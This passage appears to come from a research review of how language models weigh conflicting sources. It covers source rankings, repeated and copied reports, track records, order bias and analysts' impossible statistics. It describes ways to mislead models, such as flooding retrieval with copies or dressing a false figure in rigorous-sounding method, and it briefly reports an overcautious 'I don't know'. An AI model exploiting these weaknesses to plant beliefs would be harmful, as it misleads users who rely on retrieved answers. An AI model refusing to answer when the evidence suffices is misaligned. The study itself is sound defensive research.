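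This division did not hold when the evidence changed form. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off single heads in Gemma-2B, a small open model. They identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer after a one-sentence claim. When a coherent paragraph made the same kind of claim, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, and the effect of one went from +0.13 to −0.17. The same head can apparently carry both stored and contextual information, and its net effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

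Switching off more heads also did not always have a larger effect. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma-2B gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. Li and colleagues designed a method to avoid this problem. It selects only heads that help with every type of conflict they tried, records their outputs in a first run of the model, and adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. This generally worked better than switching heads off.

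Kawada and Kellis found a similar limit. Blocking attention to the proposed number had a large effect on arithmetic, but on systems of equations it removed only 2.5% of the proposal's effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The answers to the systems of equations were long, and the model had already copied the proposed values elsewhere in the text.

Some neurons are involved as well as heads. *MemoReason* (2026) cites work by Tighidet and colleagues (2025) on "entropy neurons", which help suppress copying from the context. Switching these neurons off changed how models responded to conflicting information. There may also be a simpler control at a higher level. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes how Minder and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in one layer that can turn reliance on the context up or down. They had fine-tuned the models to choose between context and prior knowledge on request,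 which is easier than working out which of the two is right.

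## How models weigh one source against another

Making a model rely more or less on its context can't settle a contradiction between two documents, because both are in the context. If the model's training data didn't cover the subject, its stored knowledge can't settle it either. The model's answer can then be based only on the documents and their sources.

### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) created 7,440 contradictions about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. In each one, two tables describe the same person or thing but differ in a single detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. The sources are also invented, and include government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Using tables keeps writing style out of the comparison.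 Models may also respond to how a source presents its figures, which is the subject of *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026).

Schuster and colleagues asked 13 open models to choose between the two versions, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table. Their preference score is the change in probability:

preference = P(version A, sources named) − P(version A, no sources named)

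Suppose a model gives one of two dates of birth a probability of 50%, and this rises to 60% when that date comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The score is then 10 points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original probability removes any preference the model had for a particular date. Each pair of tables also appeared in both orders, so that position would not decide the result.

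All 13 models preferred a version with any kind of named source to a version without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, but academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

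This ranking is a reasonable default, but the experiment can't show whether it leads to right answers, because neither version of a fictional fact is true. It would also be wrong in some cases. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Asking a model directly which source is more credible usually produced the same preference as having it choose between tables, but a stronger one. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the direct question produced the opposite preference.

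A model given only the type of each source could reasonably decline to choose between them. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the models gave it an average probability of 12% or less, even when the sources were named. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%.

### Repetition and copied reports

Repeating information from a weak source was enough to reverse the ranking. When two social media users each had a copy of the same table, all 13 models preferred the users' version to the government's, with an average shift of 33.9 points. When a single user's table appeared twice, the shift was almost as large, at 30.0 points. But when two users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

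A second independent user making a claim adds evidence regardless of the page layout, but the same user repeating it does not. The models instead responded to the number of tables and largely ignored the number of users.

Repetition had little effect in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic trials, perhaps because those models already preferred some answers to others, whereas models given the fictional tables had little besides repetition to base a choice on.

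Copied reports are common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, attributed the reports to invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models said yes:

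| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. The variety of outlets also affected their answers. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. It isn't clear why the models accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three.

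Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to make the right distinction, but it gave too much weight to the note. Three copies of one story should count as one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims after a single report. But with the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones, apparently because it treated the note as a warning about the story. It also accepted every false claim when three outlets reported it in different words, and a forger could easily arrange such reports.

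### Swapping the track records

A source's name is only a rough guide to its reliability, so its record of past reports should be more useful. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use such records. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where an item is or who has it. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, the model had to say which observer had the better record and choose between the observers' claims. The researchers then swapped the records and left everything else the same.

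The effect of the swap is the change in how often the model chooses a given claim:

effect = P(chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B when A's source has it)

A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 points, and a model that ignores the records scores 0. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of other features in the same way. These are the results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points:

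| Model | Identified the better source | Track-record swap | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8% | 4.7 | 0.9 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
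| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

(Two smaller Qwen models took part but gave valid answers less than half the time.)

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol were almost equally good at identifying the better source, but the swap had no effect on Qwen's choices and completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's. Misidentifying the better source doesn't explain this difference, because the swap still had no effect in scenarios where Qwen had named the better source correctly both before and after it. However, Qwen reproduced the records only roughly. In a separate test, it gave both exact counts correctly just 36.2% of the time. Part of the gap may also be due to settings, since the Qwen and InternVL models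 answered without reasoning first, while the others ran on their providers' own settings.

The scenarios don't reveal which claim is true, so the choices have no single correct answer. Even an observer with the better record can be wrong in a given case. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much the choices change instead of scoring them as right or wrong. They also warn that relying more on a feature doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

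Even so, Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for the swap if the two claims start out equally likely and nothing else separates them. Eight reports are a small sample, so the formula for coin tosses gives the better observer a reliability of (7 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 80%, and the other 50%. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no information, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the better observer's claim. A model that always chose the likelier claim would show an effect of 100 points. A model that chose each claim in proportion to its probability of being true would go from 20% to 80%, an effect of 60 points, so an effect of 0 is hard to defend by either standard.

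Sources are harder to compare when one has a better record and the other offers clearer evidence, such as a document that shows an item's full identifier instead of part of it. No one can calculate which should count for more without knowing how often partial identifiers lead to mistakes. Making the evidence clearer moved the 11 models' choices by only 1 to 15 points.

When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, all 11 models chose correctly at least 96% of the time. The models could follow the scenarios, and differed mainly in how they handled unresolved conflicts in the evidence.

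### Using sources the model rates as poor

The same gap appears when one source is obviously better than another. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used GPT-4o to write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers reading $9.5 billion. Each document carried the address of the website it imitated, and the prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. Every model could say which sources were better when asked separately.

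The table shows how often the models failed three tasks involving fan fiction:

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when fan fiction is the only source | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Answer from the encyclopedia when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

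OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia over fan fiction when the two contradicted each other, but it also nearly always repeated the fan fiction when that was its only source. It ranked the sources correctly but did not reject the poor one. Reasoning models generally did better than others, but larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones in the same family.

In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reasoning by noting that fan fiction is not a factual source. It then drafted a sentence that hinted at a grant programme found only in the fan fiction, and the final version named the programme.

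Some failures came from too much caution. Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted contradictory details into pairs of real news articles, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini's response rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, but still gave "I don't know" as the answer. The researchers counted this as a failure. They also counted giving both answers as a failure, although that would at least have told the reader about the conflict.

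### Independent evidence and shared origins

The track-record benchmark's test of independence also varied the sources' track records, and GPT-6 Sol followed those so closely, with an effect of 94.3 points, that other features had little room to change its choices. Its score of 0.7 for independence is therefore only weak evidence that it ignores whether two reports come from separate observations or from the same one. GPT-5.4, which barely responded to track records, had an independence effect of 70.2 points.

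A separate test by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They started with a single report, had the same speaker repeat it, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker a separate observation. Only the last step adds independent evidence, and it moved GPT-6 Sol by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4 by 75.0. Repetition by the same speaker made GPT-6 Sol 23 points less likely to choose the claim. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17.3 points for the repetition and 9.7 for the second speaker, which together equal the 27.0 points it moved for the separate observation.

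In medicine, several papers can report on a single trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on papers about two trials of the migraine drug erenumab, STRIVE and ARISE. When given the main STRIVE paper and two later papers, the model picked the ARISE paper as the independent one in all ten tries. But when asked separately to weigh the evidence, it counted a second STRIVE paper as independent support in all five tries. The same happened with sets of asthma and kidney disease trials. This evidence should be counted as only three cases, because repeated tries on the same papers mainly show that the model is consistent.

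Models can do much better when the prompt states how the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 counted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64, and it counted three pure copies as 2.91 reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna relied too much on the starting odds and counted the three correlated reports as only 0.67.

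Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the models weren't compared under equal conditions. The results do show that the best models can do the arithmetic. With ordinary documents, a model first has to work out which reports share an origin, then use that information without being told to.

### Event time and text order

Zhang and colleagues asked models about the situation at 2 p.m. An observation from noon is a better guide than one from 8 a.m., because things may have changed between the two. All the models in the table gave more weight to the later observation, but GPT-6 Sol moved 99.8 points and InternVL3.5-14B only 17.0.

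The order of the reports in the prompt should make no difference. A positive number in the table means a model favoured the first report, and a negative number the last. InternVL3.5-14B favoured the first by 39.4 points, and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last by 43.7.

Yang and colleagues found a more consistent preference for the first document when models summarised conflicting sources. To see how much each document contributed, the researchers measured how much more likely the summary became when they added that document to different combinations of the others. They averaged the results, a method known as Shapley values. In summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the first document's share was:

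- 69.0% when the documents were about different people or things with the same name (an equal share would be about 34%)
- 38.4% when they differed in how specific they were (about 19%)
- 35.0% when they gave different opinions (about 22%).

All seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured the first document. Shuffling the documents did not remove the bias, because the models then favoured whichever document came first.

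There is no general rule about whether models favour earlier or later sources. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites research by Su and colleagues (2024) in which larger models favoured later evidence, and Kawada and Kellis also found that later messages counted for more. The preference may depend on the task as well as the model, since writing a summary is different from choosing one of two answers.

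Triedman and Shmatikov randomised the order of documents for this reason when they tested nine models on 107 contested issues, such as drone warfare and school uniforms. They gave the models arguments from cited, authoritative sources. One-sided sets of arguments changed the models' positions on many issues, so the choice of documents to retrieve can matter as much as how the model weighs them. Sometimes a model moved away from the arguments, as when one-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to a ban.

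### Prompts that change the weighing

If a model can identify the better source but doesn't use that knowledge, a reminder might help. Zhang and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt on three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. The table shows the effect of swapping the track records, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 to 0.6 throughout | 1.0 | 4.6 |
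| Relevant facts restated in prose | | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts organised by source | | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts plus a rule for weighing evidence | | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models give more weight to track records, even though it gave them no new evidence or instruction. Organising the facts added little. The rule had the largest effect, but part of that comes from models following an instruction. The 9B model still ignored track records, although the rule made it respond more to independence.

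If a model's order bias drops after a new instruction is added to the prompt, that is weak evidence that the model understood the instruction. Adding irrelevant text of similar length cut Qwen3.5-27B's order bias from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

Schuster and colleagues also told their models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to be influenced by simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. A more specific instruction worked better for Krishna and colleagues. When they labelled papers by trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence trial by trial, it stopped counting a second paper from the same trial as independent in both cases they tried. Without the instruction, it had done so in four of five tries in each case. It still gave weight to the paper that was independent.

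A simple rule such as "count each source once" can make a model's answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule every time and so discarded good evidence. Their answers were almost exactly right without the rule and off by roughly 21 percentage points with it. The rule also made Haiku less accurate when the reports were independent, but it helped when they were copies.

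### Training and steering

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B. They trained one copy of the model on prompts with a repeated table to match the answers a frozen copy gave without the repetition. They used newspapers and individuals as sources in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing.

The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the opponent was a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The method stabilizes a model's preferences whether or not they are good. The trained model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table, so it probably gave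 genuine agreement less weight too.

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the bias towards the first document by steering the model's activations. They averaged the activations recorded when the model read each document alone, then subtracted those recorded when it read all the documents together. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations as it wrote its answer. This method requires access to the activations but no labelled answers.

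In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised accuracy on conflicts about facts that change over time from 19.5% to 38.7%, and on conflicts in a chain of reasoning from 24.8% to 37.0%. It also made all three kinds of summary more balanced. The gains were smaller in gpt-oss-20b, where accuracy on changing facts rose only from 63.2% to 64.1% and one kind of summary became slightly less balanced. Balance is the right aim only when the documents deserve equal weight, because evening out their influence could otherwise give a careless source too much influence.

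### Systems that do part of the weighing

A system can remove copied reports before the model sees them, instead of teaching the model to discount them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, using software to group copies and showing the model only the earliest report in each group. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for copies that a language model had reworded. When the rewriter also invented new details, phi4 still accepted 34%. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

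The software has to recognise the copies, which is hard when the wording changes. Comparing text caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the reworded ones. Checking whether a report contained new names, dates and figures caught 81% to 91% of the reworded copies, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source. Removing copies also doesn't help when a model believes a single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did, or when two outlets agree to publish the same lie.

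Accepting any claim backed by two separate groups of reports works badly, because any copy the software misses looks like a second source. If the software misses 8% of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Someone spreading a lie can therefore make it more likely to be accepted by publishing more copies.

*Split the Labor* (2026) leaves less of the work to the model. The model interprets each source, and a formula then adds up the evidence on the log-odds scale, as in the bridge example, and discounts sources that depend on each other. The result is exact only if the sources err independently and their error rates are known.

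Some systems estimate credibility themselves. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes one that detects a conflict between search results, such as vitamin D guidelines from 2010 and 2020, classifies it and then scores the sources. Its scoring method outperformed hand-written rules by 7.1%.

Many retrieval systems favour the retrieved text. One common method compares the model's predictions with and without a document and amplifies the difference. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) objects that this difference grows when the document is wrong, whether or not the model would have answered correctly without it, so the method gives the most weight to the documents the model should reject. The paper proposes instead using an estimate of how often the retrieved text is reliable to decide between the document and the model's own answer.

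## Whether models check evidence or respond to its appearance

Some sources have no track record or well-known name but explain how they arrived at a figure. A careful study is good evidence if it took place and its numbers are possible. A reader can often check the numbers using only the source itself.

Early work looked mainly at style. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) collected real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question affected the models' answers far more than its style did, and references or a confident tone either made no difference or made a page slightly less convincing. Unlike style, a description of a study's method tells the reader what the evidence is. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley tested whether models check such descriptions or respond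 to how rigorous they sound.

### One analyst against three colleagues

Each test is a workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity and a user asks the model for its best estimate. One case concerns customer retention, the share of a company's customers who stay. A senior partner says 85%, a bank 82% and a customer 80%, while an analyst says 49%. The other two concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

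Only the analyst's message changes in presentation. It either makes a bare claim or describes a method. A sound method comes with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. A method that doesn't suit the task is described in real technical terms, such as "heteroskedasticity adjustment", with or without statistics.

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley use a Source Preference Index:

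index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst says 50%, the others average 80% and the model answers 65%. The index is (65 − 80) ÷ (50 − 80) = 0.5, so the model's answer is halfway between the others' average and the analyst's figure. An index of 0 means the answer matches the others' average, and 1 means it matches the analyst's figure.

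### Why the numbers are impossible

In another version of the retention case, the analyst reports 75% from 2,400 customer accounts. The impossible version adds a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. Such an interval shows how far the estimate could be off because of chance in the sample, and the usual formula for its margin is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 0.017

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of roughly 3.5 points. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

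The flaws in the other two cases are less obvious and more open to dispute. The advertising analyst compared 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003, which is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if the ads had no effect. There are 3,432 ways to choose which seven regions get the ads, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. However, nothing in the message shows that the analyst used that test. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling at about 0.75 because both measurements are noisy, but they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore implausible but not impossible.

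### How much the impossible numbers counted

The experiment tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sound method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's estimate, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect.

This average hides a large difference between the cases. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, by measuring how much the model's estimate changed when each source switched between a high and a low figure. These are the averages for the six models, across all patterns of agreement among the sources:

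| Case | If the model just averaged the sources | Bare claim | Sound method | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 19% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising | 22% | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 33% | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention case, where the flaw is plain, impossible statistics added only 5 points to the analyst's share, compared with 18 for valid ones. Opus and Sonnet gave the impossible statistics no extra credit, but they didn't count the false interval against the analyst either. In the other two cases, the impossible statistics had more influence than the valid ones. One would expect this from a reader who missed the flaw, since a smaller p-value or a higher correlation normally means stronger evidence.

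The models may just have been responding to precise numbers, so Pradhan and Goley also asked them to name the source they would rely on most, without giving an estimate. Across the three cases, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the analyst with a bare claim. Opus was more careful about retention, choosing the analyst 52% of the time when the statistics were impossible, compared with 98% when they were valid and 94% when the message described only the method.

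Nonsensical methods had little influence on the estimates, so technical vocabulary alone was not enough to change them much. OLMo was partly an exception, because it named the analyst with a nonsensical method and statistics as the most credible source 78% of the time.

Hints of a conflict of interest also had little effect on the models. In some versions, an analyst who estimated high retention added, "Same model I built when I sourced them", which hinted that the analyst had brought in the deal. Such hints moved the index by an average of 0.018, while replacing a bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics moved it by 0.445. The hints were indirect, and a plainer warning might have had more effect.

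### Finding the flaw and trusting the source anyway

Pradhan and Goley then showed each model the analyst's message by itself and asked it to review the claim as a statistician. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so they counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. They also used another model to check whether the written reasoning in the group chats questioned the flawed statistic:

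| Case | Named the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Questioned it in the chat | Still endorsed the analyst after questioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 12–29% | 48–77% |
| Advertising | 0–23% | 1–5% | 84–96% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 1–6% | 32–96% |

(The ranges are across models. The last two columns leave out GPT-5.4, whose reasoning was not available.)

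In one retention chat, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but gave the analyst "significant weight" anyway. It estimated 52% to 55%, when the analyst had said 49% and the other sources averaged about 82%. In a disease chat, Opus warned that the correlation of 0.97 might indicate overfitting, then cited it as a strength. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models adopted answers they had rejected when acting as judges.

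The advertising results are weak evidence of whether models use what they know, because the models rarely recognised that flaw even in isolation. Disease prevalence is a better test. Five of the six models named the flaw in at least 75% of their reviews but seldom mentioned it in the chat. The sixth, GPT-5.4, named it in 20% of its reviews.

The figures for questioning are approximate, because a researcher who labelled 100 samples of reasoning by hand disagreed with the automated judge on 19 of them about whether the model had questioned the source. The judge found an endorsement in 92 of the 100, so the lower rates of 48% to 77% in the retention case suggest that noticing the flaw made models more cautious.

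The chat has more sources than the review, but its task is also different, since it calls for an estimate instead of a critique. A person asked for a quick estimate might skip the arithmetic too.

### Asking models to check

Telling the models to check the statistics in the chat did not solve the problem, which suggests that the instructions were not its only cause. Pradhan and Goley tested three additions to the prompt. Asking for critical thinking had little effect on how much the models relied on impossible statistics. Asking the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the analyst's influence when the statistics were impossible, but also when they were valid.

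The third addition was a checklist of the exact tests needed. It told models to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation was higher than the measurements allowed, and whether the method suited the study. It also told them to give less weight to sources that failed. The table shows the index before and after this was added:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
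|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made models selective, because every model that lost trust in the impossible statistics also lost some in the valid ones. That standard is strict, given that the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. Still, the checklist was not a practical remedy, because it made Opus and Sonnet trust valid statistics a good deal less and didn't make Haiku, Qwen or OLMo noticeably less trusting of impossible ones. Whoever writes the checklist also has to know in advance which flaws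 to look for.

Reasoning before answering didn't remove the problem either. The four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off showed the same pattern in both settings.

Post-training affected the two kinds of judgment differently. In OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the model from several stages of training, the difference in the index between sound and nonsensical methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61 between the first and last stages tested. The difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so learning to check them would rarely help a model predict its training text. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a distinction only when it helps prediction, but they did not test it.

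They also did not test any model newer than GPT-5.4, and a newer one may behave differently. For example, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 barely responded to track records, while GPT-6 Sol followed them completely.

### What the activations show

A model might fail to use the flaw because it doesn't detect the flaw in the chat. To test this, Pradhan and Goley trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo to separate valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one case, such as retention, and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a particular interval.

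When the claim appeared alone, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with an average score of 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. When the claim appeared among four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Probes for whether the method was sound still scored 0.83 and 0.92 in the chat. The activations apparently encoded the kind of analysis in a form shared across subjects, but not whether its numbers were possible.

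The high scores for isolated claims should be interpreted carefully because they count a probe as successful even if it gets everything backwards. In both models, a probe trained on disease prevalence scored every impossible retention claim as valid and every valid one as impossible. This suggests the probes detected features of particular numbers, such as extra decimal places, rather than a general signal that something was wrong.

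In the chat, a probe trained and tested on retention alone still scored 0.995 in OLMo, so the model's activations distinguished the impossible interval from the valid one. This result does not show whether the model used that difference.

To find which words did affect the answer, Pradhan and Goley added noise to Qwen's activations for the analyst's description, then restored them one layer at a time. The description had a strong effect when no other source agreed with the analyst and almost none when most did. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. Describing a sound method may therefore be most useful for misleading a model when no other source supports the claim.

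### Judging news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could judge the reliability of real news sites. They collected the home pages of 2,302 English-language outlets and compared six models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets' accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. All six models produced usable ratings for 2,286 of the outlets.

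The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but were less consistent on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. All the models called reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the training data link the language of some right-leaning sites with misinformation, and they do not take the difference as evidence of a political preference.

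Most of the models' success didn't depend on reading the page. Given only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when given the home page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the page. The models had probably learned the outlets' reputations in training. Reputation is useful evidence, but it doesn't help a model judge an unfamiliar site or spot a bad article in a good newspaper.

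Loru and colleagues argue that the models rely on word associations instead of applying standards. They base this partly on keywords that recurred in the models' explanations of their ratings, such as "local news" for reliable sites and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. These keywords are weak evidence of what produced the ratings, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its answer.

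*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the work, looked more directly at whether models would check evidence. The researchers gave Gemini and GPT agents tools for reading pages and searching the web, and told them not to rely on what they already knew about an outlet. Gemini searched the web for 23% of the 71 outlets, and GPT for 20%. Gemini looked at specific articles for 21% of the outlets, and GPT for 33%.

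In the later version, 50 people and a group of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents followed the same procedure for rating Italian news sites. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also valued ownership disclosure highly, whereas people paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing. On the 27 sites rated by both groups, the agents flagged every outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but also many that it rated reliable. The people's ratings showed little or no agreement with NewsGuard's, so ordinary readers are not a high standard for judging models.

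### A bias towards "true"

Sometimes a text offers nothing to check, and its appearance is all there is to go on. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half invented, and asked whether each writer was telling the truth. With three versions of the prompt, this came to 4,800 judgments. A model without a bias should call about 50% of the reviews truthful. The main comparison paired models from the same company, and the table shows how often each one answered "truthful":

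| Company | Model without reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 90.8% | o3: 54.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 66.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 55.3% | R1: 78.7% |
| Average | 71.0% | 59.3% |

Barkett and colleagues propose that reasoning interrupts a habit of accepting what people say. The averages support this, but the DeepSeek models show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the main comparison, recognised only 7% of the invented reviews when given a neutral prompt. The paired models also differ in ways other than whether they reason.

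Less biased models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the honest reviews but only 16% of the invented ones, because it called nearly everything truthful. DeepSeek V3 had little bias, yet its accuracy was only 50.5% to 54%, about the same as guessing. The highest accuracy was 74.5%, which o3 reached when the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive. With that prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 29% of the reviews truthful, down from 66.5% with a neutral prompt. The reviews had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

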